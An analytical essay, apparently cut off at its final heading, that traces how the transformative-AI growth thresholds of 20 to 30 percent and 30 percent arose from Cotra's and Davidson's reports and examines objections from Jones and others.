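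The ratio for income per person is far more sensitive to errors in the early estimates. In Roodman's figures, average world income rises from $625 in 1500 to $712 in 1820, a gain of only 14%. If the true figure for 1500 was 10% lower, the post-1950 growth rate was about thirty times the 1500–1820 rate. If it was 10% higher, the post-1950 rate was about two hundred times the earlier one. If it was 14% higher, income did not grow at all between 1500 and 1820, and there is no ratio to calculate. This is a practical reason to base a threshold on total output, whichever measure better captures human progress.

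Some of the early growth rates are also assumptions. In *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003), Maddison wrote that for the centuries before 1820 "the documentation is weaker and the element of conjecture bigger". He used some indirect evidence, such as Chinese tax registers and the sizes of towns. By 1800 about 10.6% of western Europeans lived in towns of more than 10,000 people, compared with almost none in the year 1000, which suggests that farmers were producing a growing surplus. Where he lacked such evidence, he guessed at growth rates. A review of *The World Economy* quotes his assumption that income per person in Austria, Denmark, Finland and Sweden grew by 0.17% a year from 1500 to 1820. For those countries, any ratio of later growth to earlier growth depends partly on that assumption.

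The estimates for the earliest centuries disagree more, even between series that share most of their sources. In the OECD summary of Maddison's work, population grows by only a sixth between the years 1 and 1000, while in Roodman's series it grows by 58%. Average income doesn't rise in either, so they imply output growth of about 0.015% and 0.043% a year. The ratio of growth in the industrial revolution to growth in the first millennium would therefore be almost three times as large with the OECD figures as with Roodman's.

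Work since 2020 has done little to settle how much growth sped up. Some published results based on McEvedy and Jones's population figures weaken once economists account for how the two men compiled and rounded them. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history*, surveyed existing research on both quantities but produced no new series. DeLong's notes for a graduate course, *The Practice & Scope of Economic History* (2026), still introduce the longest-run figures as "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses".

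## 2020: the comparison becomes a tenfold acceleration

The growth figure came from an attempt to forecast when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated when developers would be able to afford the computation needed to train it, using biological quantities such as the computing power of the human brain as reference points. To forecast a date, she needed a more precise definition of transformative AI than "comparable to the industrial revolution".

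The tenfold threshold began as one researcher's working definition in a draft report. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 18 September, Cotra (2020) asked for comments and warned that the report might well contain errors. It grew out of discussions with two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, but Cotra wrote that the conclusions were her own and not the organisation's. She also asked people not to share it widely in abbreviated form, for example by posting its main charts on Facebook.

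### From two growth rates to a factor of ten

Cotra restated Karnofsky's definition as software with at least as profound an impact on the world's trajectory as the industrial revolution. She then used the growth of gross world product to measure that impact. By her rough figures, world output grew by about 0.1% a year before the industrial revolution and about 1% a year after it. She put present growth at 2 to 3% a year. The threshold follows in two steps:

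1% ÷ 0.1% = 10

10 × (2 to 3%) = 20 to 30%

The two historical rates agree well with Roodman's series, in which world output grew by just under 0.1% a year from the year 1 to 1700 and by 0.84% a year from 1820 to 1870. Other periods give different ratios, but her ratio fairly describes the first phase of industrialisation.

The tenfold figure covers only the first phase of industrialisation, because growth kept rising after that. Today's 2 to 3% is 20 to 30 times Cotra's pre-industrial rate. If she had used today's rate as the "after" figure, the multiplier would have been 20 to 30 and the threshold somewhere between 40% and 90% a year. Software that met her definition would therefore speed up growth by as much as early industrialisation did, but by less than the total acceleration since 1700.

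Comparing the growth rates by their ratio rather than by their difference was also a choice. On Cotra's figures, the industrial revolution added 0.9 percentage points to yearly growth. Adding 0.9 points today would take growth from 3% to 3.9%, which few people would call a second industrial revolution. A ratio avoids this problem because it scales with the starting point, so a tenfold rise now would add 18 to 27 points.

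The calculation uses the size of the historical speed-up but not its duration. World growth took well over a century to rise from its pre-industrial rate to 1%. Under Cotra's definition, growth would increase by the same factor within a few years of the software's arrival. She explained that if developers produced transformative AI in year Y, the world economy would more than double by year Y + 4. That fits the bottom of her range, since four years of 20% growth multiply output by 2.07.

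### The condition about profitable use

The blog post *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines* quotes Cotra's definition, under which software is transformative if it makes the world economy grow ten times as fast, on the assumption that people use it wherever they could profit from it.

Under this assumption, whether software counts as transformative depends on the growth it would cause if people could use it without restriction. Suppose a company trained a system that could do most office and research work cheaply, but governments kept it out of hospitals, schools, banks and their own departments. World growth might rise to only 5%. The system would still be transformative by Cotra's definition if unrestricted use would have brought growth to 20% or more.

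Cotra had a practical reason to separate the two. She was estimating when developers could afford to train a certain kind of system. She would have needed another forecast to estimate how quickly firms would reorganise around it and what legislators would allow.

However, nobody can observe growth under this assumption. To judge whether a system qualifies, a person has to estimate how fast the world economy would grow if everyone who could profit from the system used it. That estimate depends on what else would change. An AI system that designs factories earns money only where people can build them, and one that needs scarce computer chips becomes unprofitable for many jobs once demand raises the price of chips. Two people could agree on everything the software can do and still disagree about whether it meets the threshold.

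Cotra made the thought experiment more definite in May 2021, in an interview with Daniel Filan for the AI safety podcast AXRP. She described a model that, if "dropped" into the world as it was then, would double the economy within a couple of years, with growth accelerating further from there. The baseline is therefore the world of the early 2020s, which matters if weaker AI systems raise growth before a transformative one appears. If such systems had already brought growth to 6%, the threshold would be 60% under a tenfold increase in the current rate, but under Cotra's thought experiment it would still be 20 to 30%.

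The condition is easy to overlook when applying the definition. The post that quotes Cotra's wording applied the definition to Roodman's projection of world output. The post's author measured the chart with a ruler, found that output on the median path doubles between about 2037 and 2040, and concluded that transformative AI would arrive around 2037. But Roodman projected actual output, so if firms took ten years to put the software to use, it would have existed since the late 2020s. The author meant the exercise as a curiosity and advised against using Roodman's model to predict transformative AI.

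The same gap affects the argument that a solid forecast of 3% growth until 2100 would rule out transformative AI this century. Davidson set that argument against Cotra's estimates of about a 50% chance by 2050 and about 80% by 2100. Such a forecast would rule out only transformative AI that people put to wide use. Davidson's inference therefore also depends on the plausible assumption that people and governments would not leave such profitable software unused for decades.

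In a footnote to the definition, Cotra allowed that AI could be transformative without causing GDP to behave as described. This could include AI that caused a catastrophe, or that gave one government lasting control over all the others while output grew at its usual rate. The tenfold figure is therefore a guide to the size of change Cotra meant.

### Why Cotra defined AI by its impact

Filan suggested in the interview that a definition based only on impact might be too vague, since it doesn't describe what the program looks like or what it does. Cotra thought this was an advantage for explaining what Open Philanthropy cared about. It wanted a term for whatever could be "really intensely good or intensely bad" about progress in AI, without first settling other arguments.

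She wanted to avoid arguments such as whether advanced AI would be a single unified program or something more spread out, like the many inventions of the industrial revolution, and whether a machine without feelings, or one that could not love, would count. A growth rate makes these questions irrelevant. If many specialised programs together made the world economy grow ten times faster, Open Philanthropy would have as much reason to prepare for them as for a single machine that could do everything a person can.

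Cotra considered transformative AI a slightly broader category than artificial general intelligence (AGI). She thought the term captured what mattered strategically about AGI, which was the upheaval AGI would cause. She agreed that the definition was not concrete, so Open Philanthropy staff worked internally with more specific scenarios, such as one deep learning model, or a cluster of similar ones, automating enough tasks to produce the acceleration.

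The dates affected how Open Philanthropy spent its money. Cotra told Filan that the most important question was whether transformative AI had a plausible chance, in the tens of percent, of arriving within 10 to 20 years. If it did, the organisation would put more money into AI risk relative to other causes. It could also choose more specific things to fund, because it could guess which institutions would build the technology and what kinds of system they would train. If the plausible dates were 40 to 80 years away, she thought slower work would become more attractive, such as programmes for high school students and efforts to influence political parties. The people to reach would then be those whose children might become AI researchers.

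Decisions like these depend much more on which decade transformative AI arrives in than on whether the growth threshold is 20% or 30%.

### How little the forecast depended on the number

The tenfold acceleration defined what Cotra was forecasting, but she did not calculate her dates from it. Her method has no equation that turns a growth rate into an amount of computation. She instead used what she described to Filan as a "virtual human", a program that could do the range of things a remote worker can do, about as well, as quickly and as cheaply. She believed that such a program, if trained today, would be transformative, and that something far less capable would not be.

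Cotra used an estimate by her colleague Joe Carlsmith that matching the human brain would take roughly 10^15 basic arithmetic operations per second. She thought a transformative model could be somewhat less capable than a person, but that human designers are less efficient than evolution. On balance, she guessed that in 2020 such a model would need about ten times the brain's computation to run. She then estimated how much computation training a model of that size would take.

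Economic growth enters this chain only in the judgment that a virtual human would be enough. The judgment is reasonable, because cheap copies of a capable worker could add enormously to the labour force, but she did not derive 20% growth from it with a model of production, as an economist would. A threshold of eight or fifteen times present growth would not obviously have changed any of her inputs.

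The height of the threshold did matter for separating transformative AI from AI that is merely useful, which Cotra thought could cost much less to develop. She judged it likely that models trained on short tasks, where trainers can tell within seconds or minutes whether a model is doing well, could automate more than 5% of economically valuable work or make it far more efficient. Her examples included answering customer service calls, suggesting the next line of computer code, booking appointments and tidying up citations.

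Automating 5% of all work would fall far short of a tenfold acceleration. If machines did that work at no cost, and the people who had done it moved to other work of equal value, output would rise once, by about 5%. The world economy grows that much in less than two years at its present rate.

Cotra thought a transformative model might need skills whose results become clear only after months or years, such as running a company or a research project. She called this length of time the "effective horizon" of a training problem. It was her largest source of uncertainty, and she considered anything from one second to several years plausible. Her median estimates for the computation needed to train a brain-sized network ran from about 10^31 operations for short horizons to 10^38 for long ones, a ten-million-fold difference. The gap between 20% and 30% growth is insignificant compared with that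 uncertainty.

### Objections to a growth definition

In 2021 Karnofsky published a series of posts about transformative AI on Cold Takes. He mostly used a simple definition, AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future", and relied less on Cotra's growth definition. A commenter on the series argued that neither definition was clear enough for forecasting the year transformative AI would arrive.

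One of the reader's objections is about causation. Several developments together drove the industrial revolution, and the next acceleration could also have several causes. If growth became ten times faster while software remained indispensable but stayed about as large a part of the economy as it is now, it would be unclear whether software had "caused" the acceleration. Cotra's thought experiment partly answers this by adding one system to an otherwise unchanged world and attributing the difference to it. It works less well if AI and, say, cheap energy produce the acceleration together and neither would have been enough alone. The reader considered this objection the lesser problem.

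The more serious objection is that a growth threshold excludes slow changes, even profound ones. The reader imagined world growth falling to 1% a year and staying there for 150 years. The economy would become only about four and a half times larger, yet by the end AI could run most of it and could have permanently fixed civilisation's values. People who worry about AI worry about outcomes like that, but no date in those 150 years would meet Cotra's definition if the software's potential had grown just as slowly. Cotra acknowledges such cases in general terms in a footnote but gives no way to recognise them.

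As Cotra pointed out, technology had already automated most of the work people did in 1500, which was mostly farming. Spread over five centuries, even a change that large is consistent with annual growth of a few percent. A growth threshold measures how fast a change happens, so it can miss a large change that happens slowly.

The reader's remaining objection was to the comparison with the industrial revolution. The world economy almost tripled between about 1760 and 1840, but it grew roughly 30-fold between 1940 and 2020. Output has therefore grown more in the computer age than it did during the industrial revolution, and software was essential to that growth. Someone could claim that transformative AI, or at least transformative software, is already here.

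Both increases are smaller in Roodman's series, about 1.6-fold and 17-fold, but the later one is still far larger. The objection is strong against the verbal definition but much weaker against Cotra's. The reader's own figures correspond to growth of about 1.4% a year in the earlier period and 4.3% in the later one, a threefold acceleration, whereas Cotra required a tenfold one. Her definition excludes the computer age because it considers only how much growth sped up, not the total increase.

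Karnofsky agreed that the term was vague and said he would not use it with superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, because they need questions with clear answers. But he thought the term described something important, and he had not seen a better way to describe it. He liked Cotra's definition, including its footnote, and believed most people could get a good idea of what it meant.

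The reader disagreed and thought "transformative AI" was hardly clearer than "advanced AI" or "powerful AI". The reader asked why, if the concept was too loose for superforecasters, it was suitable for a forecast of a single year. Karnofsky had forecast a more than 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. His defence works for a grantmaker, who needs only a rough idea and a rough probability to decide whether to take a possibility seriously. It works less well for comparing people's forecasts, because two forecasters who give different years may have different events in mind.

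They also disagreed about whether AI that did all the work of science would raise growth this much. Karnofsky's series focused on systems that could automate everything people do to advance science and technology. The reader thought this could happen gradually, with the automated share of research rising from 90% to 99% over years of growth at familiar rates. Karnofsky believed that enough automation would make progress dramatically faster than ever before, though he did not consider this self-evident or rigorously proved. Cotra's definition does not settle the disagreement, because it specifies the size of the effect without assuming which abilities would produce it.

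The post on Roodman's model also made a more practical complaint. When planning how to reduce the risks, the date that matters is the point of no return, after which people can no longer change the outcome. The post considered it quite likely that this point would come several years before transformative AI in Cotra's sense, though it could also come several years later. This matters for Open Philanthropy because a funder who waited for the growth threshold might find that the money could no longer do any good.

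### A fixed multiplier and a loose level

Cotra used a factor of ten in both the report and the interview, but her descriptions of it implied different growth rates.

| Cotra's description | Growth per year it implies |
|---|---|
| Ten times present growth, if that is 2% | 20% |
| Ten times present growth, if that is 3% | 30% |
| World economy more than doubles in four years | above 19% |
| Economy doubles every 2.5 years instead of every 25 | 32% |
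| Economy doubles within "a couple of years" | 41%, if a couple means two |

The difference between 20% and 30% comes from the choice of baseline, while the 32% figure comes from dividing the doubling time by ten, as Cotra did for Filan, instead of multiplying the growth rate by ten. An economy that doubles every 25 years grows by 2.8% a year. Ten times that rate is 28%, which gives a doubling time of 2.8 years, but a doubling time of 2.5 years requires 32% growth. The results differ because yearly growth compounds. The difference is negligible at low rates but about four percentage points at these.

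None of this affected Cotra's forecast, which did not require a specific growth rate. Davidson needed one because he wanted to use economists' views and models to assess whether growth could reach a particular level this century.

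## 2021: the explosive-growth report and the argument from past tenfold increases

Karnofsky prompted Davidson to look into whether growth as fast as Cotra's threshold was credible. Davidson noted that Cotra's 80% probability of transformative AI by 2100 was high for what sounds like an "extraordinary claim", and asked whether ordinary economic forecasting gave strong enough reasons to reject the claim.

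He published his answer in June 2021. He put the chance of explosive growth this century (the world economy growing more than 30% a year) at 10% or more. He also gave at least a 25% chance that by 2100 the world economy will be doubling only every 50 years or so, which is growth of about 1.4% a year.

The definition does not specify how long such growth must last. In the appendix where he worked out his own probabilities, Davidson used a stricter version that requires income per person to grow by more than 30% a year for over ten years, beginning before 2100.

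### Whether ordinary forecasts rule it out

Economists who project world output to 2100 mostly use one of three methods. Some fit a statistical model to income per person since 1900. In these models growth wanders around a fixed long-run average:

g_t = μ + u_t

Here g_t is growth in year t, μ is the average, and u_t is a deviation that cancels out over time. Two studies of this kind put average growth to 2100 at about 2% a year, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. Growth of 30% is then more than 25 standard deviations above that average. The result is so extreme because μ never changes, so the model cannot represent a lasting rise in growth. Davidson pointed out that it would give a constant long-run rate even if fitted to data with a clear acceleration.

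Other economists calculate future output from projections of labour, capital and technology. Most of the models Davidson looked at assume that frontier technology will keep improving at its recent rate, an assumption that rules out explosive growth.

The remaining method is to ask experts. In a 2018 survey by Christensen and colleagues, 13 economists forecast growth in world income per person up to 2100. Their forecasts averaged about 2.1% a year, and none of them gave even a 10% chance to growth above 6%. Davidson considered this the most compelling evidence against explosive growth, because experts, unlike these formulas, can allow for a break in the trend. But the survey team showed participants growth rates only for 1900 to 2000, and did not ask about outcomes with less than a 10% chance. On average, participants rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10, where 5 meant someone who had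 studied the subject without specialising in it.

Davidson's conclusion that forecasting did not rule out Cotra's threshold is reasonable but modest. A method that assumes steady growth gives no evidence for or against a break in growth, and the survey is some evidence against one. To reach even 10%, he needed a reason to expect growth to change.

### Where the 10% comes from

Davidson's reason was a feedback loop. For most of history, new ideas such as better farming methods let the population grow, and a larger population had more ideas, so growth sped up. From about 1880, people in the richer countries began having fewer children as their incomes rose. New ideas then made people richer without increasing the population, and growth in the richest countries has been roughly steady since. AI systems that could replace human workers would restart the loop, because the extra output could pay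 for more AI systems, which would have more ideas. Davidson found that standard growth models, including ones designed to explain the steady growth of the twentieth century, often produce explosive growth once machines can do nearly all human work, including research.

In his appendix he turned this into a probability. He put the chance of a "virtual worker", AI able to do anything a top-quality employee could do remotely, at about 45% by 2080. If it arrived, he thought there was an 80% chance that it would tend to cause explosive growth, and a 75% chance that no unforeseen obstacle would stop it:

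0.45 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.27

With a small addition for other causes, this gave about 30%. The published figure of "at least 10%" is a cautious lower bound. It comes from multiplying a chance of more than 30% that the AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one in three that explosive growth follows. Davidson warned that on another day his estimate might be as low as 15% or as high as 60%.

The history of growth was part of his reason for trusting models with a feedback loop, and so for the 80%. Because of that history, he also gave a 2% chance that growth would jump again without AI of this kind, perhaps for reasons nobody can yet imagine. This possibility applies only if the virtual worker does not arrive, so it adds about one percentage point to the total. Past accelerations have little effect on his estimate unless there is a mechanism to repeat them.

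### 0.03%, 0.3%, 3%

The best-known argument in the report is a reply to the objection that 30% growth is far above any rate ever observed. No large country has sustained even 10%, and China came close only by adopting technology from elsewhere. Davidson answered that the same reasoning would have failed in the past, because growth has already risen tenfold twice. In Roodman's series, world growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. On this argument, a further rise from 3% to 30% deserves serious consideration.

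Davidson argued only that "this has never happened" is a poor reason to give 30% growth a tiny probability. He did not claim that past increases make 30% growth likely or show when it would come. He wrote that, from the historical trends alone, he would neither confidently rule out explosive growth by 2100 nor confidently expect it.

The figures support a rise in the growth rate of about a hundredfold over seven thousand years, from 0.03% to 3%, but they don't show that growth moves in tenfold steps. The division into tens is a convenience, since any quantity that rises from 0.03 to 3 passes through 0.3, just as it passes through 0.06, 0.12 and 0.24. Someone could also describe the same history as a little under seven doublings and ask whether growth might next reach 6%.

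The dates are also less firm than they look, because they mark the first time growth passed each level, even briefly. World output did not grow between 1200 and 1400, and it grew by only 0.19% a year from 1500 to 1700, so the 0.3% growth around 1400 was brief. Average growth did not exceed 0.3% until the eighteenth century, or 3% until after 1950. Elsewhere in the report, Davidson uses 1750 as the date for the sceptic who has never seen growth above 0.3%.

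On either set of dates, the second tenfold rise took far less time than the first. Davidson used this to answer a further objection, that a rise to 30% by 2100 would be quicker than any earlier tenfold increase. Since the increases had been getting quicker, he thought it a mistake to assume that the next must take centuries. But the pattern can't be used to predict when the next increase will come. By his own dates, the first rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500, a thirteenth as long. If the third had also taken a thirteenth as long as the one before, growth would have reached 30% around 1940, but it has stayed near 3%.

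Davidson compared the pause since 1970 with earlier ones. Growth was slower from 200 BCE to 1000 CE than in the previous thousand years, and it later picked up again. That pause lasted many more years, but the world economy grew only 1.7-fold during it, compared with 5.4-fold between 1970 and 2020. In a theory where larger economies grow faster, the increase in size matters more than the number of years. He took the comparison as weak evidence that something systematic, such as falling birth rates, has held growth back, and that growth may not recover without a new cause.

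In a footnote, Davidson considered the objection that people long before 1900 had seen populations grow quickly after plagues or on newly settled land, and so could have guessed that 3% growth was possible. He replied that people today can see mice and bacteria multiply much faster than 30% a year. This is a weaker parallel, since the settlers were people running an economy. His other example, that people already manage businesses growing by 30% a year, is closer, though such businesses can hire workers and buy equipment from a much larger economy.

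### Leaving out part of the record

Davidson tested how much the forecast of explosive growth depends on particular periods of history. He fitted Roodman's equation, in which growth rises with the size of the economy, to shortened versions of the data and recorded the median year in which growth would first exceed 30%.

He ran the same test on a model of his own. It divides history into periods in which world output grew 1.6-fold, and calculates the ratio of each period's growth rate to that of the period before. To project the future, it starts from today's growth rate and repeatedly multiplies it by ratios drawn at random from that list, with recent ones more likely to be drawn. Starting from today's rate avoids a known fault of Roodman's equation, which puts present growth at about 7%.

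| Data used | Roodman's equation: median year of 30% growth | Davidson's model: 10% chance by | Davidson's model: 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, from 10,000 BCE | 2043 | 2036 | 2093 |
| From the year 1 | 2051 | 2038 | 2092 |
| From 1300 | 2098 | 2037 | 2089 |
| From 1600 | 2171 | 2043 | 2117 |
| From 1800 | 2213 | 2059 | 2302 |
| Only up to 1600 | 2951 | 2054 | 2166 |

With the whole record, Roodman's equation gives 30% growth within a generation. The median date is nine centuries later with only the data from before 1600, and 170 years later with only the data from 1800 onward. The equation's exponent B, which is zero when growth is constant, falls from 0.55 to 0.18 on the early data and to 0.03 on the recent data. So growth rose both before and after the industrial revolution, but not fast enough in either period to give 30% this century. The early date depends on having both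 the slow millennia and the modern economy in the same series.

The exact years 2213 and 2951 mean little. Davidson noted that Roodman's equation fits poorly when the data start in 1300, 1600 or 1800, and that small changes to the model, the data or the fitting method could move its dates by several decades. The result for the years before 1600 is also fragile, because B rose from 0.18 to 0.50, almost its value for the whole record, when he began that series in 5000 BCE instead of 10,000 BCE.

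The claim that 30% growth is worth considering still holds after this test, because Davidson's own model gives such growth some chance this century with every version of the data. But the test weakens the case for treating the sequence of tenfold increases as a trend with several independent steps. One of the two steps is the industrial revolution, and the other depends on the ancient figures that Garfinkel and others distrust.

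### Benjamin Jones's objections

Benjamin Jones, an economist who had written an influential paper on AI and growth with Philippe Aghion and Chad Jones, reviewed the report. He praised its clarity and balance and agreed that growth had accelerated enormously. He argued this without relying on ancient statistics. People cannot live below a certain income, so if incomes had always grown at the modern rate, people a few centuries ago would have been too poor to survive. American income was about $3,000 in 1870, and if it had grown 1.8% a year until then, it would have been about $85 in 1670.

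Jones nevertheless thought 30% growth very unlikely, and objected first to the use of ratios. A rise from 0.3% to 3% is tenfold, but growth was 0.1% or 0.03% in some periods, and measured from those rates the rise is thirtyfold or a hundredfold. If the early rate was zero, the ratio is infinite. Jones asked whether anyone would then conclude that growth of 300%, or infinite growth, was possible. The difference between the rates is much steadier, at about three percentage points whichever early rate one chooses. He concluded that there is historical precedent for growth rising by three points, but not by anything like thirty.

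He is right that nothing in the data makes ten special. The same series that gives a tenfold increase for one pair of periods gives thirtyfold or more for others, so another thirtyfold increase would continue the pattern as naturally as another tenfold one. Forecasts also depend on whether changes in growth are measured as ratios or differences. Davidson acknowledged in a footnote about his own model that using ratios brings explosive growth much sooner. He chose ratios because in Roodman's equation each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by a constant. This is a good reason only if one accepts the feedback loop behind the equation.

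Jones next described what 30% annual growth would mean. Income per person would double every 2.5 years and be 1,000 times higher after 25 years. Americans now have about 100 times the income a person needs to survive, so those 25 years would have to multiply income by a factor ten times as large as all of human history has.

The sum is slightly too high. Growth of 30% a year for 25 years gives

1.3^25 ≈ 706

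and the figure of 1,000 comes from rounding the doubling time down from 2.6 years to 2.5. The mistake is unimportant, as a thousandfold rise would take just over 26 years. "Ten times" is more misleading, because it divides one multiple by another. At 30% a year, income would rise a hundredfold, as much as in all of history, in about 17.5 years, and so 25 years would repeat the historical rise about 1.4 times over. That is still extraordinary. Jones's point survives the correction, though it makes sustained 30% growth hard to believe without ruling out a short burst.

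He also objected that growth at this pace would mean replacing most buildings, machines and transport systems within a few years. Airline owners and pilots would resist technologies that made their planes and skills worthless, and governments already struggle to protect displaced workers at ordinary rates of change. He added that most people live in countries that have yet to adopt much of today's technology.

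Jones put most weight on bottlenecks, the tasks that stay slow while others speed up. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine, yet agriculture's share of American output has fallen from about half to a couple of percent, because higher productivity made food cheap. Computing has improved by more than 30% a year for decades without raising overall growth. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them would not get anyone across town faster. Research also faces delays, since a machine that proposes a new theory of physics may have to wait for people to build a larger particle collider.

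### The economists of 1600

Davidson broadly agreed with Jones's criticism of ratios and said it made him less inclined to rely on the argument. One of his two reasons for keeping it was a thought experiment in which two economists in 1600 debate whether growth could ever reach 3% a year. The first notes that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.03% to 0.3%, and might do so again. The second objects that the ratio depends on uncertain ancient figures, that growth has risen by at most 0.3 percentage points in all of history, and that an economy doubling every 25 years would be absurd. The first economist turned out to be right.

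The example shows a weakness in Jones's preference for differences. If growth can rise only by as much as it has risen before, it can at most roughly double, a limit that every large acceleration breaks. By that rule, economists in 1600 could have expected growth of no more than about 0.6%, and people today could expect no more than about 6%. But Davidson chose the date knowing what followed. An economist who made the tenfold argument in 1920, soon after growth first passed 3%, would have waited a century without seeing 30%. The argument has succeeded once in a handful of cases, which is reason not to dismiss the possibility of another tenfold increase out of hand, but is too little evidence to say how probable it is.

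As his second reason, Davidson proposed a rule to stop the ratio from growing without limit, which was to count only growth rates that human societies had kept up for several consecutive doublings of world output. A rate near zero would not qualify, because output would hardly have doubled at all.

The rule keeps the ratio finite, but applying it to Roodman's series does not give ten. Output grew by about 0.07% a year from 5000 BCE to the year 1, which is about five doublings, and by 3.1% a year from 1913 to 2019, which is nearly five. The 0.3% step between them does not qualify. Growth averaged 0.31% a year between 1500 and 1820, but output doubled fewer than one and a half times, and the rate was rising throughout. Without that step, there is a single jump of more than fortyfold. The rule therefore does not answer Jones's complaint that the number ten is arbitrary, though it does answer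 his suggestion that ratios lead to absurdity, because it gives a definite result.

### What remained in dispute

Davidson also suggested that AI could make the world much richer by letting everyone live like the people who already spend $1 million a year. Average world income is about $10,000, so this would be a hundredfold rise, which would take about 18 years at 30% growth a year. He thought it would need little new infrastructure, which is doubtful, because the rich spend their money on large houses, travel and other people's time. Jones objected that this described poor countries catching up, and said he saw no account of how AI would fix corruption, civil conflict or weak property rights. Davidson replied that lack of skills also keeps countries poor, and that AI could supply skills directly.

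Davidson argued that political resistance would not prevent explosive growth if even one region were willing to automate, since others would copy it or it would come to dominate the world economy. But if a country with 1% of world output grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, it would still need about 20 years to reach half of world output, and even then the world as a whole would be growing by only 16 or 17%.

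Jones and Davidson came closest to agreement on how long 30% growth could last. Jones calculated that a century of it would multiply income 250 billion times, which he considered practically the same as infinite growth, but he found a limited period, such as a decade, more plausible. Davidson agreed that 30% growth becomes less plausible the longer it is supposed to last.

The disagreement about bottlenecks comes down partly to one number. Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income would rise by only 50%. Davidson's figure was a fourfold rise. A standard formula for combining two kinds of work, a and b, each set to 1 today, is

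Y = (f × a^ρ + (1 − f) × b^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Y is output, f is the share of work that AI takes over and ρ measures how easily one kind of work can substitute for the other. When ρ is negative, each kind is essential. If a becomes infinite and b stays the same, output rises to (1 − f)^(1/ρ). With f at one half, Davidson's value of ρ = −0.5 gives 4, and Jones's 50% gain corresponds to a ρ of about −1.7.

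At 30% a year, a fourfold rise would last a little over five years and a 50% rise about a year and a half. Sustaining that rate for ten years would require a nearly fourteenfold rise. By the same formula, a rise that large would require AI to become infinitely productive at about 73% of tasks with Davidson's value, and at about 99% with Jones's. Neither figure allows for AI inventing ways around the remaining tasks, a possibility that Davidson raised. He put the chance of an unforeseen bottleneck at 25%, but said he had done very little research on the question. That 25% is the least well-supported part of his 30% estimate, and the history of growth rates cannot provide better support for it.

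## Why 30 percent and not 20 percent

Growth of 20% a year is enough to meet Cotra's definition of transformative AI, which Davidson set out to test, but he set his own threshold at 30%. He gives no reason for the higher number in his report's main text, footnotes or glossary. He comes closest at the start of his blog post, where he notes that the world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900 and asks whether it could grow ten times faster, at 30%. The threshold is therefore ten times one estimate of present growth. Any fuller explanation has to be inferred from how he used the number.

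### Ten times which rate

Davidson's report uses two records of growth. Economists who expect the future to resemble the recent past look mostly at frontier income per person, while the case for explosive growth is based on total world output over the past 10,000 years. A tenfold increase in the growth rate gives a threshold of 20% on the first record and 30% on the second. Other reasonable baselines give thresholds below, between and above these.

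| Measure of growth | Growth per year | Ten times that |
|---|---|---|
| American income per person since 1870 | 1.8% | 18% |
| Frontier income per person, rounded | 2% | 20% |
| World output in 2026, at market exchange rates (IMF forecast) | 2.6% | 26% |
| World output since 1900, rounded | 3% | 30% |
| World output in 2026, at common prices (IMF forecast) | 3.1% | 31% |
| World output in the 20 years before Davidson's report | 3.65% | 37% |

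Davidson used more than one baseline. He wanted his own model for projecting growth to start from the economy's recent growth rate, which he took to be about 3.5%. If he had defined explosive growth from that figure, his threshold would have been 35%.

The frontier rate is no more certain, because it depends on which countries and decades it covers. Other rich countries have not grown as steadily as the United States. Davidson notes that growth in England and in western Europe as a whole was noticeably faster in the second half of the twentieth century than in the first.

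The 20% and 30% thresholds both come from multiplying growth by ten, but they start from different measures of growth. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and explosive growth from the spring of 2023, the research scientist Tamay Besiroglu proposed to call growth explosive if it was at least ten times the annual rate of the past century and lasted at least a decade. The economist Matt Clancy took the past century's rate to be the 2% growth of GDP per person, which made the threshold 20%. He pointed out that a decade at that rate would bring about 90 years' worth of progress, and that 90 years had once been enough to get from covered wagons to rocket ships. Besiroglu then applied the figure of about 20% to gross world product, but that already grows by about 3% a year, so a tenfold acceleration of it would be 30%.

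### Why Davidson measured total output

In a footnote, Davidson gives two reasons for using world output instead of world income per person. He was forecasting world output, so its history was the natural data to use. He also found that the argument for explosive growth is strongest with this series. Income per person has also sped up over the long run, but it fits the feedback-loop models less well.

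The first reason follows from Cotra's definition, which already referred to world output. The second explains why he studied the series, but it would be a poor reason to base a threshold on that series, because picking the measure most favourable to a conclusion can easily overstate the case.

A better argument for the 3% baseline, which Davidson does not make, is that the baseline and the multiplier should come from the same measure. The factor of ten comes from the history of total output. Someone measuring the next acceleration by income per person should multiply the 2% baseline by about 25, the speed-up in Maddison's figures for that measure, rather than by ten. That gives about 50%.

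This argument favours 30% over a 20% threshold like Clancy's. It does not rule out the lower end of Cotra's range, because she put world output growth at 2 to 3%, and the IMF's figure at market exchange rates falls between those figures. But no current estimate of world growth is as low as 2%, so the middle or top of Cotra's range fits "ten times present growth" better than the bottom.

### What 30% means per person

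The table below converts growth in world output into growth in average income, assuming the population grows 0.8% a year, and compares the result with the 2% growth in frontier income.

| Growth of world output | Growth of average income | Multiple of the 2% frontier rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19% | 9.5 |
| 21% | 20% | 10 |
| 30% | 29% | 14.5 |
| 31% | 30% | 15 |

A tenfold acceleration in growth per person requires world growth of only about 21%. The stricter definition in Davidson's appendix, 30% growth in income per person, requires world growth of about 31%.

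The extra nine or ten percentage points come from multiplying population growth and catch-up growth by ten, along with growth in frontier income. But population cannot grow ten times as fast as it does now. Ten times today's 0.8% is 8% a year, and Besiroglu put the biological limit at a few percent. Rising incomes would have to supply nearly all of the missing growth.

Although this makes 30% look like an arbitrary demand on living standards, Davidson's theory provides a defence of it. If AI systems restarted the feedback loop between output and ideas, the combined number of human and AI workers could grow far faster than 8% a year, even if the human population stopped growing. If what matters is how fast the whole workforce and its output expand, total output is the right measure, and the 29% growth in human incomes is a consequence.

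### The baseline is falling

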